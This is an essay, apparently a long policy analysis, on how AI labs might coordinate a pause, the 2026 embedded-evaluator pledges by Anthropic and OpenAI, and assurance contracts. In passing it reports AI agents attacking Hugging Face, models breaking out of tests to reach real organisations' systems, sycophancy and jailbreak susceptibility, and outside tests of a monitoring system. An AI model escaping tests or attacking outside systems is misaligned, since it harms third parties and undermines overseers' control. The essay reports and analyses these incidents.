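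If the return is 0.75, a player who contributes gets back less than the contribution, although the pair gains 1.5. A leader who knows the return still has a reason to contribute, because doing so persuades the follower to contribute too. The follower knows that the leader would not have contributed if the return were 0, so the return must be 0.75 or 1.5, which averages 1.125. That is more than 1, so the follower contributes, and each player ends up with 1.5 instead of the 1 they would have kept. In the experiment, leading by example raised contributions and earnings when only the leader knew the return, but going first had no effect on the total when both players knew it.

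An AI lab might have private information of this kind, such as an alarming result from an internal test. Rivals could reasonably take an expensive pause more seriously than an essay about danger. But Anthropic's delay probably gave rivals less information than it might have. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei stressed that no safety incident had caused it. A rival that already thought Anthropic unusually cautious would have learned little about the technology from the delay.

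None of those experiments was an assurance game, but Edward Cartwright, Joris Gillet and Mark van Vugt used one in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (2013). They put players in groups of four whose payoffs depended on the least cooperative member, as in the Texas experiment, and one player chose publicly before the rest. Some groups did better with a leader, but efficiency stayed low in most, and leaders who volunteered did no better than those picked at random. The calculation for B and C above suggests a reason. Moving first removes doubt about the leader, but the other three players must still worry about each other.

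### The argument over stopping alone

In March 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a comic dialogue in which a pause supporter keeps proposing an agreement with China and an opponent keeps replying that America mustn't pause alone. Alexander argued that almost nobody wanted a unilateral pause. He cited the activist group PauseAI, which asks for a treaty that China would also sign, and David Krueger, a speaker at the pause protests. Krueger wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and then the rest of the world. In *Open Thread 427*, Alexander added that good objections to a pause exist, but complained that people rarely discuss them.

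No step in Krueger's plan requires anyone to stop alone, so nobody has to knowingly accept the loss of 4. But each step is still a simultaneous agreement, and the company leaders would need as much confidence in each other as the labs did in the original example. A conditional pause avoids the danger of going first but leaves open what would make everyone stop together.

By November some people were arguing for stopping alone, and Alexander had written a post against them, "Against SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He describes SURA as the view that people at a frontier company who think it is behaving recklessly should leave immediately and explain their concerns to the media and governments. Other replies were mainly about whether the company itself should stop.

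Alexander wants to preserve a fallback called Plan C. As Buterin summarizes it, companies that take alignment seriously would widen their lead over those that don't, then pause together just before AI becomes really dangerous. They would concentrate on making one system safe and release it at the last moment before the others catch up.

The three-lab example supports part of Alexander's case, since a lab that stops alone and gets no followers loses 4. A comment in the 2023 debate over *AI pause will likely backfire* had already raised a selection problem, which is that a lone halt gives an advantage to the least responsible actors. The labs most likely to stop alone are the most cautious, so a failed first move could leave the frontier to less cautious rivals. A lab that uses up its lead on an early pause also can't use it for a later one, when the danger might be greater.

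But Plan C has its own coordination problem, because it requires the careful companies to agree on a pause when the models are most powerful and the reward for cheating is largest. This is the final stage in the ten-stage example, where cooperation fails first. The plan therefore depends on those companies having assurance preferences and recognising each other in time, after years of competing.

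Alexander's first choice is Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he calls it "trustless" because neither side could defect even if it wanted to. Chip factories and data centres would register and accept inspections, and the chips would eventually carry software that let either country halt them. Who went first would hardly matter once this system existed, but someone still has to build it.

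### Trying a pause and taking it back

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving accused Alexander of attacking a weak version of the idea of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability research too. It moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them. If others don't pause in response, the company resumes training.

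Being able to call off a trial early makes a large difference to whether A should go first. Suppose A loses only L, instead of the full 4, when it calls off a trial, and still gets 3 if the others follow. If r is the probability that they follow, A should try when 3r − L(1 − r) > 0, or r > L/(L + 3).

| Loss if nobody follows | How likely C must be to follow |
|---|---|
| 4 (the full loss) | More than 57% |
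| 2 | More than 40% |
| 1 | More than 25% |
| 0.5 | More than 14% |

Compensating the first lab for part of its loss would have the same effect. The table assumes a shorter trial is just as persuasive, which may be wrong. A rival that needs months to debate its response might not respond before a six-week pause ended, and a free rider could wait for the pause to end.

The right to resume also needs a limit. If A can leave after its rivals have joined, they face the same risk as before, and a free-riding A would leave. The safest offer would let A resume if nobody joins by a certain date, but bind it once the others have joined. An assurance rival would then have a good reason to follow, because the offer lapses if it doesn't. If nobody follows, A still can't conclude that its rivals are all free riders, because B might have been willing to join but unsure about C.

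Irving also rejects the claim that a company would always find a conditional pause easier to accept than a unilateral one. A company that promises to stop if its rivals stop must act on ambiguous evidence about what they are doing and why, which companies rarely do. A company that stops alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and adjust the definition later to fit what others do.

This is a strong objection to vague conditional offers. If a rival postponed a training run by six weeks, for example, Anthropic would have to decide whether the rival had slowed down deliberately or was waiting for chips. Under Irving's plan, the company must still judge at the end whether others have really paused. The practical advantage is that it has to stop before making that judgement, so it can't use unclear evidence as an excuse to wait indefinitely.

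Anthropic's delay resembles a mild version of this plan. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from expanding the models' capabilities to compliance, safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were moving. Smaller-scale research continued, which will recover some of the lost time. A few hours after the announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible future limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, but not a matching delay. Anthropic had tied any extension to its own progress on safety, so its rivals couldn't prolong the pause by joining it.

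OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more safety tests, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. So leading labs can stop for a few weeks and restart, but a pause that short doesn't show how a lab would cope with a long one.

### Could everyone restart after a long stop?

Another worry is that a successful pause could be hard to reverse. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that the world would fail to restart AI for an extremely long time, because people won't forget something so valuable. But the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, expects that a pause would probably lead to an AI winter, a long period of little funding and slow progress. wolajacy argues that rapid progress depends on a huge flow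 of investment, and that investors will be hard to bring back once that momentum disappears.

Anthropic's share price rose on the day it announced its delay, but investors might react very differently if the whole industry stopped. If only one lab stops for six weeks, investors can expect it to resume, or they can put their money into its rivals.

wolajacy's argument is also less relevant to moving first than it appears. If a joint pause would permanently damage AI development, the problem is that joining is worth less than 3 even when everybody joins. A lab that believed this would have no reason to follow a leader, however trustworthy. Grace's view keeps the original payoffs roughly intact and makes a trial easier to justify.

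### What a country or a company signals by going first

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project applies the trial pause to countries. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. Negotiations for an international slowdown would follow. If they failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. He thinks a domestic slowdown would not be enough, because making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

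The plan depends heavily on what China believes. If Beijing has assurance preferences but doubts American intentions, a pause could remove an important part of that doubt. If Chan is right that Chinese policymakers don't expect a crisis soon, the pause would have to persuade them that the danger is real. The experiment by Potters and colleagues suggests it could do so if China thinks American labs know something it doesn't. But China might instead decide that the Americans were mistaken, and use the time to catch up.

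Another weakness is deciding when to give up. Judging whether a government "seems determined" to race means relying on the kind of ambiguous evidence that Irving thinks companies handle badly, and governments may not do much better. A longer negotiation gives China more time to respond, but each month makes failure more damaging. A fixed review date would limit the loss, although a rival that planned to cheat could stall until then.

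Buterin objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted the same way. Plan C fails that test because it calls for companies that consider themselves the good ones to build powerful AI first, and their rivals can all consider themselves the good ones too. He thinks Plan C is gentler in tone than openly nationalist calls to win the race, but in practice the same plan.

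If every lab followed that rule, they would end up in the equilibrium where nobody joins. But the moral test doesn't settle what a lab should do when its rivals refuse to follow the better rule. A lab that always acts as if others will cooperate would lose 4 whenever they don't. Buterin's comparison also supports a more practical criticism. Until the final pause, a company following Plan C behaves exactly like a company that only wants to win. Its rivals can't observe its good intentions, so its conduct gives them no reason to raise their estimate of r.

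The three-lab model offers less guidance for individual employees. A resignation is hard to reverse, and it is informative to outsiders because the person gives up a well-paid job. But if the most worried employees leave, those who remain may care more about winning, which could push the lab towards free-rider preferences. It is unclear which effect would be larger, and it may depend on whether the person leaving knows something the public doesn't.

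Anthropic relies on a different way of getting rivals to follow, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". One company shows that responsible practices are possible, and market pressure spreads them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies usually become much more interested in a practice after hearing about it a few times. If a rival loses enough good candidates by refusing to adopt a practice, that loss can turn it from a free rider into an assurance lab. In the three-lab example, the loss would have to be worth more than 2.

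Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but worries that candidates may name a safety practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how important that practice is. He also argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead by example, which encourages others to copy the race as well as the safety practices, even though a company could set the same example from second place.

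Job candidates may admire a company for admitting outside evaluators, and rivals can copy that without falling behind. A company that slows down might attract some candidates for the same reason, but it could lose others who want to work on the most advanced models. The competition for staff that spreads a modest safety practice might therefore do little to encourage a slowdown, or even discourage one.

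## What followed when Anthropic committed first to embedded evaluators?

Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, and Altman matched the promise within hours. But both companies negotiated for weeks over what evaluators could see and publish, and the programme OpenAI announced on 16 November gave evaluators much less access than employees have.

### A trade of test results in 2025

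Anthropic and OpenAI had each run their own safety tests on the other's public models once before, in June and early July 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini through OpenAI's developer API, and ran the same tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters that operate outside the model, because they would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic's team couldn't use any test that depended on reading a model's private reasoning.

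Neither company's models did clearly better. Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help simulated users do harm. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with and flattering users. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* summarised OpenAI's tests, in which the Claude 4 models were good at putting higher-priority instructions first but less good at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training.

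This was a sensible arrangement for companies that didn't trust each other much. They exchanged results before publication and released their reports on the same day, 27 August, so an unfair report would probably have led to another in return. Little was at stake, because customers were already using the models. The companies published even though Anthropic had blocked OpenAI's access to its tools that month over a possible breach of its terms of use, according to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*.

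In the 2025 exercise, which the companies called a pilot, each gave its rival access and got the same access in return. In 2026 they pledged to admit outside evaluators. A company that does this gets nothing comparable from its rival, but it can show the evaluator unreleased models that it would never show a competitor.

### What evaluators could do before the pledge

By the time Amodei published his essay, several labs had already worked with outside evaluators, often Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the dangers of the AI agents they use internally. Evaluators usually worked under restrictive terms. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it did so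 under a non-disclosure agreement, and METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the test.

OpenAI went further in the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had.

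OpenAI was trying out embedded evaluation more than seven weeks before Anthropic's pledge. On 12 August, Anthropic had also let METR begin a long review of its internal data. Amodei's essay set a higher standard for access and publication. Altman promised "employee-like access" in his reply, and OpenAI said some days later that assessors should have "editorial independence", as Reuters reported.

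### Accenture, the researchers' letter and the White House Accord

On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's work would include assessing the alignment of Anthropic's models, testing their safeguards and red-teaming them (deliberately trying to make them misbehave). In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies said they each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic acknowledged that it was still working out many details, and that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

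On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter's minimum terms were that frontier companies should not own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on the evaluator's findings. The letter, which had more than 200 signatures by October, also asked for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

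Accenture does a lot of other business with Anthropic. The two companies formed a joint business group in December 2025, when Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation work directly, although it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The letter's minimum terms allow direct payment, but they seem to rule out commercial ties as large as Accenture's. Faculty may still do honest work, but Accenture, its parent company, has a commercial reason to prefer that it find nothing damaging.

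METR meets the letter's financial terms more easily because it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, as its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains. But critics, including David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. An evaluator with the right expertise and no ties may be hard to find in such a small field. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), even though it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

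On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document with four safety measures. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that the companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

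The accord extended outside evaluation from two companies to six but committed them to much less than Amodei had asked for. It doesn't specify how the reviews should work, so a company could probably comply by hiring an auditor for a few weeks and showing it selected documents. It also gave OpenAI a weaker promise to cite than Altman's pledge. When OpenAI announced its evaluators in November, it said they supported its commitments under the accord and didn't mention the pledge.

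### Who decides what evaluators may publish?

As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to a rival. One proposal would have lab employees watch evaluators work. Another would stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

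That second proposal would make a shared regime harder to run. In the three-lab example, the labs share evaluators, who can see whether each lab is keeping the same promises. Evaluators confined to one lab can't make that comparison, and exclusive contracts would quickly use up the available evaluation organisations, most of which are small.

Anthropic's position seems to have softened by 8 October. It told Reuters that it was inaccurate to say it had sought significant control in all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before could decide on their own methods, conclusions and publications. It kept the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. If Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, counts as new, it would have less freedom than Amodei's essay promised. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports,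 and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

METR's review of Anthropic gives some idea of how such terms work in practice. Until 29 October, METR had access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times. METR was able to publish this finding on 5 November, even though it was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down.

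But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

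McCandlish's second reason is better than the usual appeal to trade secrets, because publishing methods for faster progress could make the race worse. But outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence this reason covers, so they have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that Anthropic chose to withhold. A government body with access to the full report could reduce this problem without revealing the methods to rivals.

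McCandlish also said the review was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised, so it isn't evidence that the company has kept its pledge, though it does show what a well-informed outsider can contribute. thezvi reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the report with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Checking a company's conduct against its own commitments is one of the main jobs Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to do.

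Evaluators can also censor themselves. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The on-site work was planned for two days but took six, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. METR and Redwood edited the tone and emphasis of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they said the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. A right to publish can't remove that pressure as long as evaluators need the company's invitation to come back.

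### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

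OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a statement that Financial Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described in their open letter. They denied that the researchers' safety concerns had anything to do with the decision to fire them, and said the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

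OpenAI hasn't said what the breach was, so outsiders can't judge which account is right. The effect on evaluators may be similar either way. An employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs, two of them apparently over contact with outside organisations, has good reason to say as little as possible to an outsider. Balesni said that former colleagues were already afraid to speak. If that fear is common, evaluators could have broad formal access and still learn little from the people who know most.

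### Does OpenAI's pilot meet Altman's promise?

OpenAI signed its first agreements with four organisations. thezvi quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo Research will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities. A broader second assessment depends on agreement about its scope.
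- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, and both sides intend to follow this with about eight weeks of deeper work in early 2027.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promise in September | Access comparable to an employee's, and publication without editorial control | Employee-like access and editorial independence |
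| First evaluators | Faculty, with others to follow | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Details still open in October | Agreed topics and models, selected staff, no internal Slack |
| Duration | Investment planned over five years | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Funding | Anthropic pays Accenture; nonprofits would use their own money | METR takes no payment |
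| Right to publish | Trusted evaluators decide; Anthropic can approve reports by new ones | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Sensitive information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable | Much the same for Apollo, which may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo's terms come close to what Amodei promised on redaction, but fall short mainly on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the assessors has access to Slack, the messaging tool where staff discuss their work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which includes her comments, also reports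 that if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but makes it hard for employees to report something that only insiders could know.

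OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. The programme also gives outsiders access to things they rarely see, such as unreleased models, training data and records of flagged behaviour. Even narrow access can be useful, since METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in their three weeks at OpenAI over the summer.

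Even so, the critics seem right about the promise. An employee doesn't usually leave after six weeks, need permission to talk to colleagues or work without the company's messaging system. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI also acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR's first assessment is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. thezvi thinks the pilot falls well short of Altman's commitment but is still worth having, and hopes it will lead to broader access. But Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wants to abandon quietly.

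Comparing the two companies is harder than the table suggests, because critics could examine four sets of OpenAI's terms but knew much less about Faculty's. OpenAI's programme could look worse partly because OpenAI disclosed more. Anthropic has the right to approve new evaluators and redacted heavily, which suggests that it, too, gives outsiders less freedom than the September essay implied.

### Google, Meta and xAI

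Google, Meta and xAI have made a weaker public commitment than Anthropic or OpenAI. All three signed the White House Accord (xAI as SpaceXAI), but it doesn't require an evaluator to work inside the company, see unreleased models or publish anything. Signing it doesn't show whether a company has given an evaluator access to its offices and systems.

Google, Meta and xAI have some experience to build on. Google and Meta joined METR's pilot assessment in February, and METR lists xAI among the companies that have given it access to models. But they did this without making a pledge to match Anthropic's, and it doesn't show that Anthropic's pledge changed what they do.

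### Did Anthropic's pledge cause OpenAI's?

The assurance account would predict OpenAI's quick reply. But a lab that only wanted to appear to join would have replied just as fast, and both companies faced several other pressures to act as they did.

The July security failures are probably the most important. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken out of tests and reached real organisations' systems. OpenAI was already admitting METR and Redwood in July and August, so Anthropic's September pledge can't explain why OpenAI let outsiders in at all. The pledge better explains the standard Altman adopted, because the summer arrangements had offered nothing like employee-level access or independence in publishing.

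Public pressure was also high in September. An Anthropic researcher had resigned with dire warnings that caught lawmakers' attention, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Such pressure gives companies more reason to announce agreements promptly than to secure good contract terms, which few people will read. California sued OpenAI over its safety record the same week the company announced its four evaluators. The lawsuit can't have prompted the agreements, though, since OpenAI had said on 9 October that it was finalising them.

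Planned share offerings could explain both the promises and the limits on them. An outside evaluator's approval helps a company convince investors that its models are under control. But those investors are also paying for the company's trade secrets, which gives it more reason to restrict what evaluators see and publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised a lot and then bargained over confidentiality, which fits this explanation.

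Both companies may also have expected the law to require evaluation soon. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, includes a role for independent verification organisations, which a government would license to check AI companies. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on such organisations in September. Anthropic had backed the bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day he signed. A company that expects compulsory evaluation gives up little by starting early and may get to influence the rules. OpenAI said it hoped its pilot would help establish best practices for the industry.

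These explanations could all be true. I suspect the security failures and the expected laws made some kind of evaluation programme likely at both companies, and Amodei's pledge determined when OpenAI promised one and how much it offered.

This limits what the case can show about harder commitments. In the three-lab example, a lab that joins alone loses 4, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have feared a comparable loss from admitting evaluators. METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's data for a month when Amodei made the pledge. If a lab loses little by admitting evaluators alone, there was never much of a stalemate for the pledge to break. OpenAI was much slower to follow when Anthropic's first move meant giving up time, as its training delay did in November.

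The pledge gave people inside and outside OpenAI something specific to demand. Before he lost his job, Balesni saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they needed to, since Altman had already publicly promised that access. Nobody had a good answer, he said. Without the pledge, four outside teams at OpenAI would have looked like generous progress, and critics would have had no agreed standard for calling them inadequate.

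A more detailed first pledge would have been more useful. Amodei's essay described what evaluators should be able to do, but Anthropic named Faculty before it had settled how long evaluators would stay, which staff and messages they could see, or how they would report. Altman could therefore match the pledge in a sentence. If Anthropic had published a sample contract that set those terms, OpenAI would have had to accept them or explain publicly which ones it refused.

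## Can pledges that bind only when enough others sign end the stalemate?

A threshold pledge binds its signers only once a stated number or set of actors has signed, so nobody has to go first. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its funding goal. Economists call the contractual version an assurance contract. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, by contrast, applied even if no other company followed.

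### Why even a free rider would sign

Suppose the three labs each receive the same contract, which obliges them to join the evaluation scheme only if all three sign. If any lab refuses, the contract is void and the stalemate continues.

A lab that signs gets 3 if both rivals sign and 0 otherwise. A lab that refuses always gets 0, because its refusal voids the contract. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing and is better if both rivals sign, which game theorists call weakly dominant. The loss of 4 can't happen, since no lab joins without the other two.

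The same reasoning holds in the free-rider version. As with a binding conditional promise, a lab can't get 5 by staying out if its rivals won't join without it, so it has to choose between joining for 3 and staying out for 0.

The contract also means a lab needs much less confidence in its rivals. An assurance lab had to be more than two-thirds sure that both rivals would join without the contract, but now signing is the better choice if there is any chance that both will. A lab doesn't need to know whether its rivals are free riders, because both kinds of lab gain by signing.

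The contract can still fail. A lab that is certain one rival will refuse gets 0 either way, so it has no reason to sign. If two labs refuse, neither gains by changing its mind alone. A small cost of signing makes this worse. If legal advice costs each signatory 0.3 whether or not the contract takes effect, a lab should sign only if it thinks the chance of both rivals signing is above 10%. That threshold is far lower than two-thirds, but a lab that considers the scheme hopeless still won't sign.

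### What if two signatures are enough?

Requiring all three signatures gives every lab a veto. A lab that prefers the race can block the scheme by not signing. A lab that wants the scheme can also use its veto to bargain. If C won't sign until A and B pay it 2 each, A and B would each still come out ahead by 1, so they might agree. But A and B can make the same demand, and if all three hold out for payment, it is hard to tell whether they want the scheme at all.

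An obvious remedy is to let the contract take effect once two labs sign, and bind only those that signed. The table compares the two contracts in the free-rider version.

| Rivals that sign | Three needed: lab signs | Three needed: lab refuses | Two needed: lab signs | Two needed: lab refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Both | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

With the lower threshold, free riders won't sign, because refusing is never worse than signing. If both rivals sign, the lab that refuses gains 5 while they each lose 4. If only one rival has signed, a second signature binds two labs to a scheme that needs three.

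Assurance labs don't do much better. If both rivals sign, an assurance lab gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing, but signing risks making it one of only two members. If each rival signs with probability q, signing is worth 3q² − 8q(1 − q) and refusing is worth q². Signing is better only when q is above 80%, compared with 82% without a contract.

The example is unusually strict because two members can't run a useful scheme. If a real scheme worked with four labs out of five, a threshold of four would protect the members from a loss and take away each lab's veto. But every lab would then prefer to be the one that stays out and free-rides. No threshold can remove both the veto and the free ride, so the organisers have to decide which worries them more. They can also require the signatures of the most important labs, as some treaties do with states, so that only those labs have a veto.

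### Refunds, and a payment for signing

Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman analysed the version for raising money in *Provision of Public Goods* (1989), where people offer contributions towards something with a fixed cost. If the offers reach that cost, known as the provision point, the project goes ahead. Otherwise everyone gets a refund. Bagnoli and Lipman showed that this arrangement can produce an efficient result, but they assumed that people know how much the project is worth to each other, and they ruled out some equilibria as implausible.

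If each of the three labs offers 2 toward the verification tool that costs 6, and the scheme is worth 3 to each of them, a lab that offered any less would stop the project and lose its net gain of 1. Offers of 2.5, 2.5 and 1 would also work, so the labs still have to settle who pays more. Every lab offering nothing is also an equilibrium, because the tool still isn't worth buying alone.

The refund also protects a lab only if the others don't pay for the tool. The lab doesn't get its money back if they pay and then refuse to join the scheme, so the labs would do better to put the promises to pay and to join in one contract.

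Alexander Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract, from *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), adds a payment to signers if the contract fails. Suppose a sponsor promises 0.5 to each lab that signs the three-lab contract if too few others do. Signing now yields 3 if the contract succeeds and 0.5 if it fails, compared with 0 for refusing, so a lab does better by signing whether or not it expects enough rivals to sign.

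If all three labs see this, they all sign and the sponsor pays nothing. The sponsor could lose at most 1, because a failed contract has at most two signatories. In Tabarrok's model, the sponsor is an entrepreneur who charges the signers when the contract succeeds. A fee of 0.3 per lab would still leave each with 2.7.

The payment would also make a refusal more informative. In the original game, a lab that stayed out could be either an assurance lab or a free rider. Under this contract, both types would sign, so a lab that refused would probably either prefer the race to any scheme or doubt that the others would keep their word.

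But the payment can attract the wrong signatories. Suppose C secretly dislikes the scheme and would lose 1 under full membership. It would still sign to collect the 0.5 if it thought the chance of success was below one-third. If the scheme then succeeded, it would contain a member with a strong reason to cheat. The sponsor would also need a lot of money to be believed, because 0.5 is an eighth of what a lab loses by joining alone, and an eighth of the value of a lead at the frontier could be an enormous sum.

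### Letting each actor name its own condition

In these contracts the organiser chooses the threshold, but in another family of mechanisms each participant states its own condition. *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods* (Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple mechanism of this kind, which Reischmann and Oechssler published in 2018. Each player names a number k, meaning "I will contribute if at least k of us do, including me." A central system compares the statements and works out who has to contribute.

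In one example, five players have one token each, and every token contributed pays 0.4 to each of the five. Each player ends up with 1 if nobody contributes and 2 if everybody does. The players could be AI labs, and the tokens could be staff time for shared safety testing.

| Statements | Who contributes | What each lab gets |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C ask for at least three, D for at least four, E for all five | All five | 2 |
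| As above, but E makes no offer | A, B, C and D | E gets 2.6, the others 1.6 |
| As above, but D also makes no offer | A, B and C | D and E get 2.2, the others 1.2 |
| All five ask for all five | All five | 2 |
| A, B, C and D ask for all five, and E makes no offer | Nobody | 1 |

With the statements in the first row, E gains by withdrawing its offer, and then so does D. A, B and C keep contributing, because if one of them also withdrew, the other two would stop and all five labs would return to a payoff of 1. D and E can free-ride because A, B and C set undemanding conditions. If every lab instead requires all five to contribute, E's withdrawal would reduce its own payoff from 2 to 1, so it stays.

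The outcome with three contributors is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no change could help anyone without hurting someone else. D and E would each lose 0.2 if all five contributed. Proving that a mechanism reaches Pareto-optimal outcomes therefore doesn't prove that everyone will take part.

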